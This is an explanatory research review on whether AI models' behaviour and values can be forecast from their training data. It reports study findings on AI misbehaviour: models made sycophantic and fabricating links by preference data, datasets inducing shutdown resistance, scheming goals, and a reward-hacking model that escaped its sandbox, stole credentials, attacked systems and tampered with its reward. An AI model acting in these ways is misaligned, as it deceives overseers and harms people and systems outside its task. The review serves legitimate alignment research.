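The disparity of a feature is 1 if it appears only in the preferred response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, in pairs about health, a hyperlink feature appears in 50% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. Its average disparity is 0.3. If the average in the other pairs is 0.1, perhaps because preferred responses are generally longer, Δ is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This predicts that training will teach the model to add more links to answers about health.

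Bhalla and colleagues found that, across groups of features, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes after training. When they started from particular kinds of prompt instead, the predictions explained 58%. They find the lower number unsurprising because a kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

These are the most accurate quantitative forecasts of behaviour discussed here, but the task is easier. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the result mainly shows that a model learns what distinguishes the preferred responses on familiar requests. It doesn't show that the method can forecast an effect like emergent misalignment, where the behaviour appears on prompts unlike those in the training data.

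The inspection revealed problems in a dataset that people actually use. Some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests than before. Other pairs rewarded flattering replies to people with speculative ideas about physics, or links in answers on sensitive subjects. Both behaviours became more common after training, and nearly all the links the researchers checked were invented. The researchers didn't have to list these behaviours in advance, because they browsed descriptions that a language model had written for each group of examples.

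The preference data alone didn't always determine the result. Bhalla and colleagues searched the preference data for examples of questionable fan fiction and removed them, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more similar examples in data from an earlier training stage. They suggest that other preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had, so a forecast from the preference data alone would have missed part of the cause.

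### Forecasts from reading the data

Reading the training examples requires no access to a model's internal activity. In their simplest test, Chen and colleagues gave leading language models 100 training examples and a description of the model to be fine-tuned, then asked for a probability. The 17 forecasters had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had balanced accuracies of 48.8% and 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

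Models forecasting the effects of their own fine-tuning did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448. These models were weaker than the other forecasters and might have forecast badly for any model, so the result doesn't show that models have no insight into themselves.

Chen and colleagues got much better results by splitting the forecast into four signals:

- The base rate, α, is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs. (It has nothing to do with the scaling factor α of Wang and colleagues.)
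- Coherence, γ, is a rating of how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward the failure mode. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another uses the report to give a rating.
- Broad spillover, B, is the dataset's highest coherence rating for any of the 16 failure modes.
- Susceptibility, b, is how often the model already gives the bad answer before fine-tuning.

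Chen and colleagues' forecaster is a logistic regression, which multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. They set the weights using the results of fine-tuning 12 weaker models, then tested the forecaster on five stronger models and new datasets. It had an AUROC of 0.801, a balanced accuracy of 69.7% and a Brier score of 0.134.

It isn't obvious which signal deserves the credit. B has by far the largest weight, 2.40 compared with 0.96 for α. But dropping B does no harm, because γ contains almost the same information (their correlation is 0.97). Dropping α lowers the AUROC to 0.655. The following comparison uses weights from slightly less training data, which is why the full forecaster scores 0.797 instead of 0.801:

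| Signals | AUROC over all cases | AUROC within one failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| α and b | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| α, b and B | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

Predicting from each failure mode's base rate alone, without looking at the dataset, gives a better AUROC than any of the prompted language models. But a developer usually wants to know which of several datasets is most likely to cause a particular failure. The base rate is the same for all of them, so it can't rank them, and its AUROC within a failure mode is exactly 0.5. Adding b raises this AUROC to 0.700, but b doesn't depend on the dataset either, so the gain comes from differences between models. The further rise to 0.800 comes from reading the data.

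The forecaster uses little information about the model. For a given dataset and failure mode, only b changes from one model to another, and its weight is small. Yet when Chen and colleagues analysed the fine-tuning runs used to set the weights, the separate effects of failure mode, dataset and model left about 40% of the variation in outcomes unexplained. Some of this is measurement noise. The rest comes from particular combinations of model and dataset, which a rating of the data alone can't capture.

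Given the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the score from always answering "22%".

An alternative is to train a weaker model on the data first. Chen and colleagues showed three leading language models the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset, and the leading models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first result. One trial run on a weaker model is therefore more informative than a leading model's unaided judgement, although a forecast that uses it is no longer made before any training.

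A forecaster with a balanced accuracy of 70% would also raise many false alarms if harmful datasets were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 datasets cause a certain failure, and the forecaster correctly classifies 70% of the harmful datasets and 70% of the harmless ones. It would flag 14 harmful datasets and 294 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 22 would be correct.

The test datasets also had flaws that a careful reader could notice, unlike a love of owls hidden in a list of numbers. Language models wrote the flawed examples, and another model checked that each contained an identifiable instance of the failure. In the business data, for example, the assistant enthusiastically approves of ideas that rest on flawed premises. Chen and colleagues name larger and disguised datasets among the cases that still need testing.

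### Does better multiple-choice behaviour carry over to conversation?

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean training data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, and had a language model remove the examples that seemed responsible for a predicted failure. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested showed less misalignment after fine-tuning on the remaining 756 conversations than after fine-tuning on all 1,000.

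The improvements were small, and choosing which conversations to remove didn't always work better than removing the same number at random. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on all the data raised its average rate of bad answers by 1.28 percentage points. The rise was 1.17 points after the cleaning, but only 0.73 after random removal. For Qwen3.5-4B, the cleaning reduced the rise from 2.05 points to 0.92, while random removal increased it to 4.08.

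They then tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model holds a free conversation with the model under test and another scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Over 1,500 conversations with each version, the average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the cleaned data. The difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned versions is too small to distinguish from zero. Shorter audits, with at most ten turns, also showed no sign that cleaning the data helped.

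Ordinary conversations may contain too little harmful material for cleaning to make a difference. When Chen and colleagues made sycophantic business advice 10% of the data, cleaning reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions by 26% in one model and 59% in another. But they didn't run the conversational audits on those models. The audits also tested the cleaning rather than the probabilities, so we don't know whether the forecaster's AUROC of 0.801 would hold for behaviour in open conversation.

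### Datasets that surprise their readers

The effects of the 6,575 datasets of Ye and colleagues are harder to predict by reading the data. Each dataset contains about 150 prompts and responses, and fine-tuning a small Qwen model on it makes the model more likely to show one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting like someone from the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

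Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The results cover 21 researchers, 64 datasets and 168 predictions. The researchers typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset. After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that many datasets produce several of the behaviours, so they scored the answers in two ways:

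| What counts as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset produces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% exaggerates how well GPT-5.6 Sol understood the data. When it didn't name the target behaviour, it usually answered that the model would resist shutdown, which 67% of the datasets in the study produce. Someone who always gave this answer, without reading anything, would be right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers were. Ye and colleagues believe the behaviour is so common because the small model often answers questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal, and fine-tuning on their datasets makes it more willing to engage with such questions.

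Scoring only the target behaviour removes this advantage, since each of the eight behaviours was the target equally often. GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than the researchers. But we can't infer from its 57% how it would do on other datasets, because Ye and colleagues chose the 64 based on how many of three GPT-5.6 models had identified the target. For each behaviour, they took two datasets whose target no model had identified, and two each whose target one, two and all three models had identified. This fixed the three models' average accuracy on the 64 datasets at 50%.

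A multiple-choice question also gives away much of the answer. A version without options is closer to the situation of a developer, who has no list of eight possibilities to choose from. In that version, Claude Opus 4.8 read every dataset in the collection and listed up to four likely side effects. Its best guess fully matched the target behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for 37%. For another 19%, nothing on its list matched.

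In another respect, the test is easier than a developer's task, because every dataset in the collection has a side effect and the multiple-choice version had no option for "none of these". A reader could do well on it and still wrongly predict side effects for most harmless datasets. Adding ordinary datasets to the collection and asking for probabilities would show how often readers make this mistake.

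Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on the datasets, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour became more common in all five. A forecast from data alone can succeed only if the data have similar effects on different models. Number lists mostly don't have similar effects, but more than 90% of these datasets affected the Llama models, even though Ye and colleagues had selected them using a Qwen model. The more surprising datasets had less consistent effects. Of the datasets whose target behaviour all three GPT-5.6 models had missed, only 53% affected all five models.

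The 72% figure may overstate how much the data determine behaviour. A dataset passed if it made the behaviour more frequent than was usual for the model, and Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary fine-tuning data also do this for some behaviours. The largest of the five models had only 14 billion weights, so the result may not extend to leading models.

Some side effects don't even recur in the same model. For an extended version of the collection with 18 behaviours, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the original small model again on 540 of the datasets. The target behaviour rose above its usual rate in 75% of cases. The side effects that failed to return were mostly weak, but they limit the accuracy of any yes-or-no forecast, because even someone who had already fine-tuned the same model on the same data would sometimes predict the next run wrongly.

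### How much of the forecast comes from the data?

None of these methods requires training the target model on the candidate dataset, but most of them use a good deal besides the data:

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Can it find a behaviour that nobody named? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | Internal activity, the model's own responses and a vector for each trait | No |
| Mean-activation injection | Internal activity, test questions and a scaling factor | No |
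| Concept-level inspection | Internal activity and a sparse autoencoder | Yes |
| Four-signal forecaster | Results of earlier fine-tuning runs, two language models as readers and the target model's answers to test questions | No |
| Reading by a person or language model | The reader's own knowledge | Yes, if the reader gets no list of options |

Reading the training data comes closest to forecasting from data alone, but it is also the least reliable method when the reader gets no help, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested prompted language models. Their four-signal forecaster does better partly because it uses 154 earlier combinations of model and dataset to learn how often each failure mode emerges and how much weight to give the ratings. Like a forecast of loss from smaller training runs, it therefore relies on new models and datasets behaving like the earlier ones.

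Methods that use internal activity include information about the particular model that isn't in the data. In principle, they could explain why the same number list affects one model and not another. The evidence for them is still limited, since Wang and colleagues tested only a few datasets and Bhalla and colleagues tested their method on familiar prompts.

The published scores don't show which method is best, because each group used different data and asked a different question. Ye and colleagues' collection would allow a direct comparison, since it includes results for open models whose internal activity anyone can record. Researchers could choose every setting, including the scaling factor, using half of the datasets, then forecast the results for the other half. Concept-level inspection would have to work without rejected responses. Bhalla and colleagues have already built a version that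 does, and used it to find the earlier fan fiction examples.

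## Does the argument reach values and goals?

The forecasts tested so far are about how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. A value would also have to guide the model's choices in new situations, so two models can give the same answer to every prompt in a test and still have different values.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created such a pair in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. One copy of a language model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and never mentions cost. Another copy read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. Testing on similar examples could not have distinguished the two models.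 But when the charter's crew cost more, the first copy still chose it 90% of the time, while the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Calling either preference a value would be generous, since the test covered only one kind of decision. However, the first model kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised that crew's price, so its preference did more than break ties.

### The optimistic argument

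The case for forecasting values from data has four premises:

1. Training data contain stable regularities about what people and AI systems value.
2. Networks learn regularities in an order that we can know in advance.
3. What a network learns persists through later training and carries over to new situations.
4. A disposition that persists and carries over in this way is a value.

If all four hold, someone who knows the data can forecast the model's values. Belrose and Pope (2024), who also worked on the grafting experiments with images, defend a similar conclusion in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* without relying on the order of learning. They argue that gradient descent shapes nearly all AI systems to imitate some distribution of data. If the data show a goal being pursued, a model that imitates them well will act as if it had a similar goal, so they conclude that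 goals are "easy to predict".

### What the text contains about values

The best evidence for the first premise comes from removing text about AI from the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of terms to flag documents about AI, including fiction about hostile machines. They replaced the flagged documents, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. A model trained on the filtered data chose harmful actions in test questions 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the full text. Ordinary text evidently contains regularities about how AI systems behave, and these regularities affect the model.

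But these regularities conflict, because a large corpus describes both honest people and liars, and both loyal and treacherous machines. Its statistics describe the whole mixture, while an assistant usually acts as one character. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which of several contradictory patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

Some values also leave few traces in the data. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) notes that the guidelines for people who rate a model's answers don't cover compassion for animals. It also cites a finding that raters agree on which output is good only about 70% of the time. So the premise is true of some values, but we can't tell whether a model will adopt a regularity just from knowing that the data contain it.

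### Values would come late

The strongest evidence that we can know the order in which a network learns is that language models consistently go through a unigram stage. But that stage comes at the very start of training, concerns low-order statistics and later fades. Values would probably be learned late and depend on high-order statistics.

Whether the report "I ran all the tests and they passed" is honest depends on what happened earlier in the session, perhaps thousands of tokens before. The words are the same either way, so you can't tell an honest report from a false one by the n-grams within the sentence. A disposition towards honesty would also have to cover reports about money and medicine, which share few words with reports about software.

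Simpler patterns can help a network learn high-order ones faster, as in the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, and the same may be true of honesty. A forecaster would have to identify those simpler patterns before training, and nobody has done this for any value. So far, the distributional simplicity bias gives almost no support for predicting a network's values from its training data.

### Does it persist?

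Tice and colleagues study alignment pretraining, which means choosing pretraining data so that the model behaves better. They trained four language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They removed this text for one model. For two others they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the harmful option in one model's documents and the good option in the other's.

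The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one of them, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own preferences. Tice and colleagues had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 separate. These are the shares of harmful choices before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant):

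| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations. When the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. This is the best evidence that a disposition from pretraining can persist through post-training. The disposition also carried over to questions without matching documents.

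It is less clear how much the experiment shows about values. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50%, and the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect guessing by a small model. The added documents may have supplied an answer where the model had no settled disposition. Tice and colleagues also note that the questions are simple and that they didn't use reinforcement learning. In a further test, alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

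Two of the results would have misled a forecaster who only counted documents. The model trained on text about harmful AI chose harmful actions most often before post-training, but less often than the ordinary model afterward. The timing of the good examples also mattered. When the researchers added them only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining, the model chose harmful actions 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were spread throughout, but the late stage used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

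Later data can also reverse the effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 dispatch examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. After this change, the model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter chose the charter's crew 13% of the time instead of 90%. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

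This result is less surprising given that the 164 examples were the only fine-tuning examples that favoured one motive over the other. The other 8,028 fit both equally well. But a forecaster would have to find every such example in the post-training data. If 2% of the conversations that Tice and colleagues used had favoured a competing motive, the forecaster would have had to find 43,000 of them.

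The models also generalized poorly to situations the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. In one experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed those five almost perfectly whether or not it had read about the charter. It followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% of the time if it had not. In another experiment, models read about a fictional programming language and were then fine-tuned on examples that used only half of its special rules. They followed the remaining rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

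The later data need not even concern the value in question. Seawell and colleagues started with a small Llama model that had read synthetic documents about compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on general helpfulness data and another on code. They tested all three on English questions about animals:

| Model | Score for compassion |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% |
| After helpfulness data | 35.7% |
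| After code | 65.2% |

After reinforcement learning on similar material, the helpfulness model scored 15.4% on a multilingual version of the test, and the code model scored 30.3%. The starting model would have scored roughly 44% on that version. The two runs used different graders, so the subject of the data may not explain the whole difference in their scores. The English comparison also used only 30 questions.

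Larger developers have reported mixed results too. According to Baines and colleagues, an OpenAI study from March 2026 found that such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning. An Anthropic study from May 2026 found that documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in new tasks, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. The effects can therefore persist, but predicting whether they will requires knowing the whole sequence of training stages, not just the data that first taught the disposition.

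### The same behaviour for different reasons

The fourth premise is partly a matter of definition. Belrose and Pope defend what they call goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a disposition that persisted and carried over to new situations would be a value, even if nothing else inside the model corresponded to it. The definition of a value used here allows for this, since it doesn't require a separate component that stores a goal. But a limited set of situations may not reveal which disposition a model has.

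A model might be honest because it favours honesty, or because honest answers have earned it high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to tell these apart. They fine-tune one copy of a model on synthetic documents which state that graders reward a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while the company's leadership prefers the opposite. For a second copy, they swap the two preferences. They then measure

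grader gap = (share of outputs with the feature when the grader rewards it) − (share with the feature when leadership prefers it)

If the two shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The reversal matters because a single set of documents might simply make the feature more familiar.

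The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while preferences between other authorities changed less. They also tested a situation where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. What the documents had taught the model about the grader affected the late checkpoint's honesty far more than the early one's. An ordinary honesty test would produce a single percentage, which wouldn't show this dependence.

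To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tasks. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The measurement requires further training, so the results are for altered copies of the model rather than the model itself.

These results show that a forecaster could easily predict the behaviour correctly but still get the value wrong. They don't refute the fourth premise, because a stable disposition to satisfy graders would itself count as a value under the definition.

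### How many goals fit the training data?

Many goals could produce good behaviour in training, so some researchers have tried to estimate which kind is more likely by comparing how many goals there are of each kind. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of this argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

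In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies this to schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. A schemer can have almost any goal beyond the current training task, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these can give it a reason to score well now. So more possible schemers than non-schemers fit the training data.

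In the strict version of the argument, gradient descent will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so we should assign scheming substantial probability unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. He concedes that this version is "not especially principled".

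Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. In their example, a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers for most of the other pairs, so counting functions would lead us to expect a network that can't add. Yet trained networks do learn to add pairs they weren't trained on.

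Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them does not explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on other data.

Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know no reason to favour one. Gradient descent is much more likely to produce some outcomes than others, so counting the possibilities is of little use in predicting the result. They add that a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape, whereas networks tend to learn functions that vary slowly. They put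 the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Critics answered in the comments that one should count settings of the network's weights rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, as Mingard and colleagues found in small networks, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. But whether it predicts a schemer depends on the share of settings that produce each goal. Suppose the intended goal has a share of 0.01 and there are 1,000 schemer goals. If each schemer goal has a share of 0.000001, they add up to 0.001, and the intended goal is ten times as likely as a schemer. If each has a share of 0.0001, they add up to 0.1, and a schemer is ten times as likely as the intended goal. Nobody has measured these shares for goals in a large model.

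Carlsmith also considers whether schemers might have simpler goals and doubts that this matters much. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty, each concept uses a millionth of the model's weights. Any capable model already has to represent what its developers want, so adopting that as a goal may add very little complexity.

Belrose and Pope's reply defeats the strict argument, because an unweighted count gives the wrong answer for addition. It is less effective against the hazy argument. We know networks have learned to add when they pass tests on new sums. But a schemer would also pass tests, because it behaves well whenever it expects to be graded, so passing is weak evidence against scheming. Neither side forecasts which goal a particular dataset will produce. Such a forecast would require measuring the networks' inductive bias, as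 in the experiments where networks had to choose between colour and shape.

### When the model produces its own training data

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples exist before training starts, so anyone with access to them can count what they contain. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own graded attempts, and each round of training changes the next attempts. The statistics of those attempts don't exist in advance, so a forecaster can work only from the starting model, the tasks and the grader.

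Suppose that a model learning to program sometimes edits the tests instead of fixing the code, and that the grader doesn't notice. Gaining reward by cheating in this way is called reward hacking. If the starting model tries the exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the probability that it turns up at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Attempts | Probability that the exploit turns up |
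|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Someone who read 1,000 attempts before training would probably see no sign of the exploit, although it would almost surely appear in a run of 100,000. Training then reinforces it. As a rough illustration, suppose that each rewarded use doubles the exploit's probability. The first use takes 10,000 attempts on average, the next 5,000 and the one after that 2,500. After 13 uses and about 20,000 attempts, the model would cheat 82% of the time. Half of those attempts come before the exploit first appears. By chance, about one run in 20 would still not include the exploit after 30,000 attempts.

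Measuring a model before reinforcement learning begins can help predict what it will learn. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes recording how often the model already produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out the separate steps. Training can easily amplify a solution that appears once in five attempts, but one that appears once in 100,000 may never receive a reward. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some could carry out every step but never produced a complete solution during training, and did not improve. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps made large gains possible.

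The same measurements would work for exploits, but a developer would need about 30,000 attempts at a task to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 exploit even once, and would have to recognise the exploit when it appeared. Supervised data could also change the result by teaching a model to combine steps that it had never combined.

The main evidence on how reward hacking affects a model's wider behaviour comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. It learned to cheat in training. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.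 The checkpoint this training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

The model appeared aligned when no grader was evident and misbehaviour offered no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of pursuing reward beyond the current task. The model therefore fits what Carlsmith calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker rather than a schemer. Its behaviour also differs from the broad hostility that followed fine-tuning on insecure code, and a forecast of a generally malicious character would have been wrong.

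This is strong evidence that what a model learns from cheating can spread to far more serious actions. However, Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only a plausible cause of recent security incidents, and comparing the model with its starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of cheating from that of extensive further training. Because they chose environments with known flaws, it was easy to predict that the model would cheat in them, but knowing the flaws wasn't enough to predict how far the cheating would spread.

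The starting model matters here too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two open models fine-tuned on examples of exploits gained about the same ability to find new ones but different tendencies to use them. When asked to look for exploits of 13 new types, both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

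### A fair test of forecasting values

Existing forecasting tests don't address values or goals. Chen and colleagues, for example, limit their conclusion to supervised fine-tuning. A test of values would have to define a value as a choice between outcomes, such as honest reporting over finishing a task, and check whether the model makes that choice when the two conflict.

The situations should vary in ways that have already exposed false values. Baines and colleagues increased what the model had to give up to follow the charter, and Højmark and colleagues changed what the model had learned about its grader. Some situations should be conversations and others long tasks with tools, because the model that had stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation. People other than the forecasters should write the situations and keep them secret until the forecasts are submitted.

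Before training, the forecasters would receive the starting model, the supervised data, the reinforcement learning tasks and the grader. They would give a probability for each outcome, such as that the trained model will report a failure honestly in at least 80% of cases even after learning that the grader rewards success. Comparing their scores with those for the same forecasts made without the training data would show how much the data helped. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a model's own checkpoints predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. Forecasts revised during training might therefore be more accurate, but they should be scored separately because part of the outcome is already visible by then.

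The most informative cases would be pairs of training runs that produce the same behaviour on ordinary tasks but different choices when the two outcomes conflict, like the two dispatchers. The forecaster would predict which model in each pair will choose honesty more often. Random guessing would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time, so 20 pairs would be enough to detect a fairly good method.

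Forty runs are feasible if they share a pretrained model. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each model they trained from scratch. Adding a billion tokens at the end of pretraining and repeating the supervised post-training would take only about 1% as many tokens as training from scratch. Including reinforcement learning would take more compute, but a test without it would miss the stage where forecasting from data is hardest.
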